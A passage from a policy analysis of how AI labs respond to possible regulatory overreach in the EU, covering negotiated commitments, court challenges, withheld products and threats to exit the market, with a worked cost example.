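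Commitments, such as a promise to keep test systems disconnected from the internet, also give officials something specific to enforce in a field without agreed standards.

When the Commission closes a case by accepting a lab's commitments, nobody learns whether the lab broke the law. Other developers get no ruling to guide them, and the lab can avoid a fine by promising what it meant to do anyway. The quick result also suits an official who wants to close the file and stay on good terms with the company. To keep commitments from reducing overreach mainly by making enforcement more lenient, the Commission should publish them, set deadlines and have someone outside the original team check that the lab has kept them.

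### Litigating, delaying or leaving

A lab can challenge any of these measures in court, but suing is riskier for some labs than others. Anthropic fought the Pentagon's label while working with other parts of the government. A smaller company that depended on federal contracts or export licences might accept an unlawful order for fear of antagonising the government.

A lab can also withhold a product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Withholding products puts pressure on officials because European businesses complain about missing out. But a delay isn't always a sign of bad regulation, since the rules are supposed to delay models that aren't safe enough to release.

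A lab's most drastic response is to leave the market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said days later that it had no plans to leave. The credibility of such a threat depends partly on how the agency treats compliant firms. In the first section's example, compliance costs €100 million, and a compliant lab can expect wrongful penalties of €30 million from the sound agency and €240 million from the overreaching one. If the lab earns €200 million in Europe before compliance costs and penalties, it makes €70 million under the sound agency. Under the overreaching one, it would lose €140 million by complying and €100 million by breaking the rules, so it would do better to leave.
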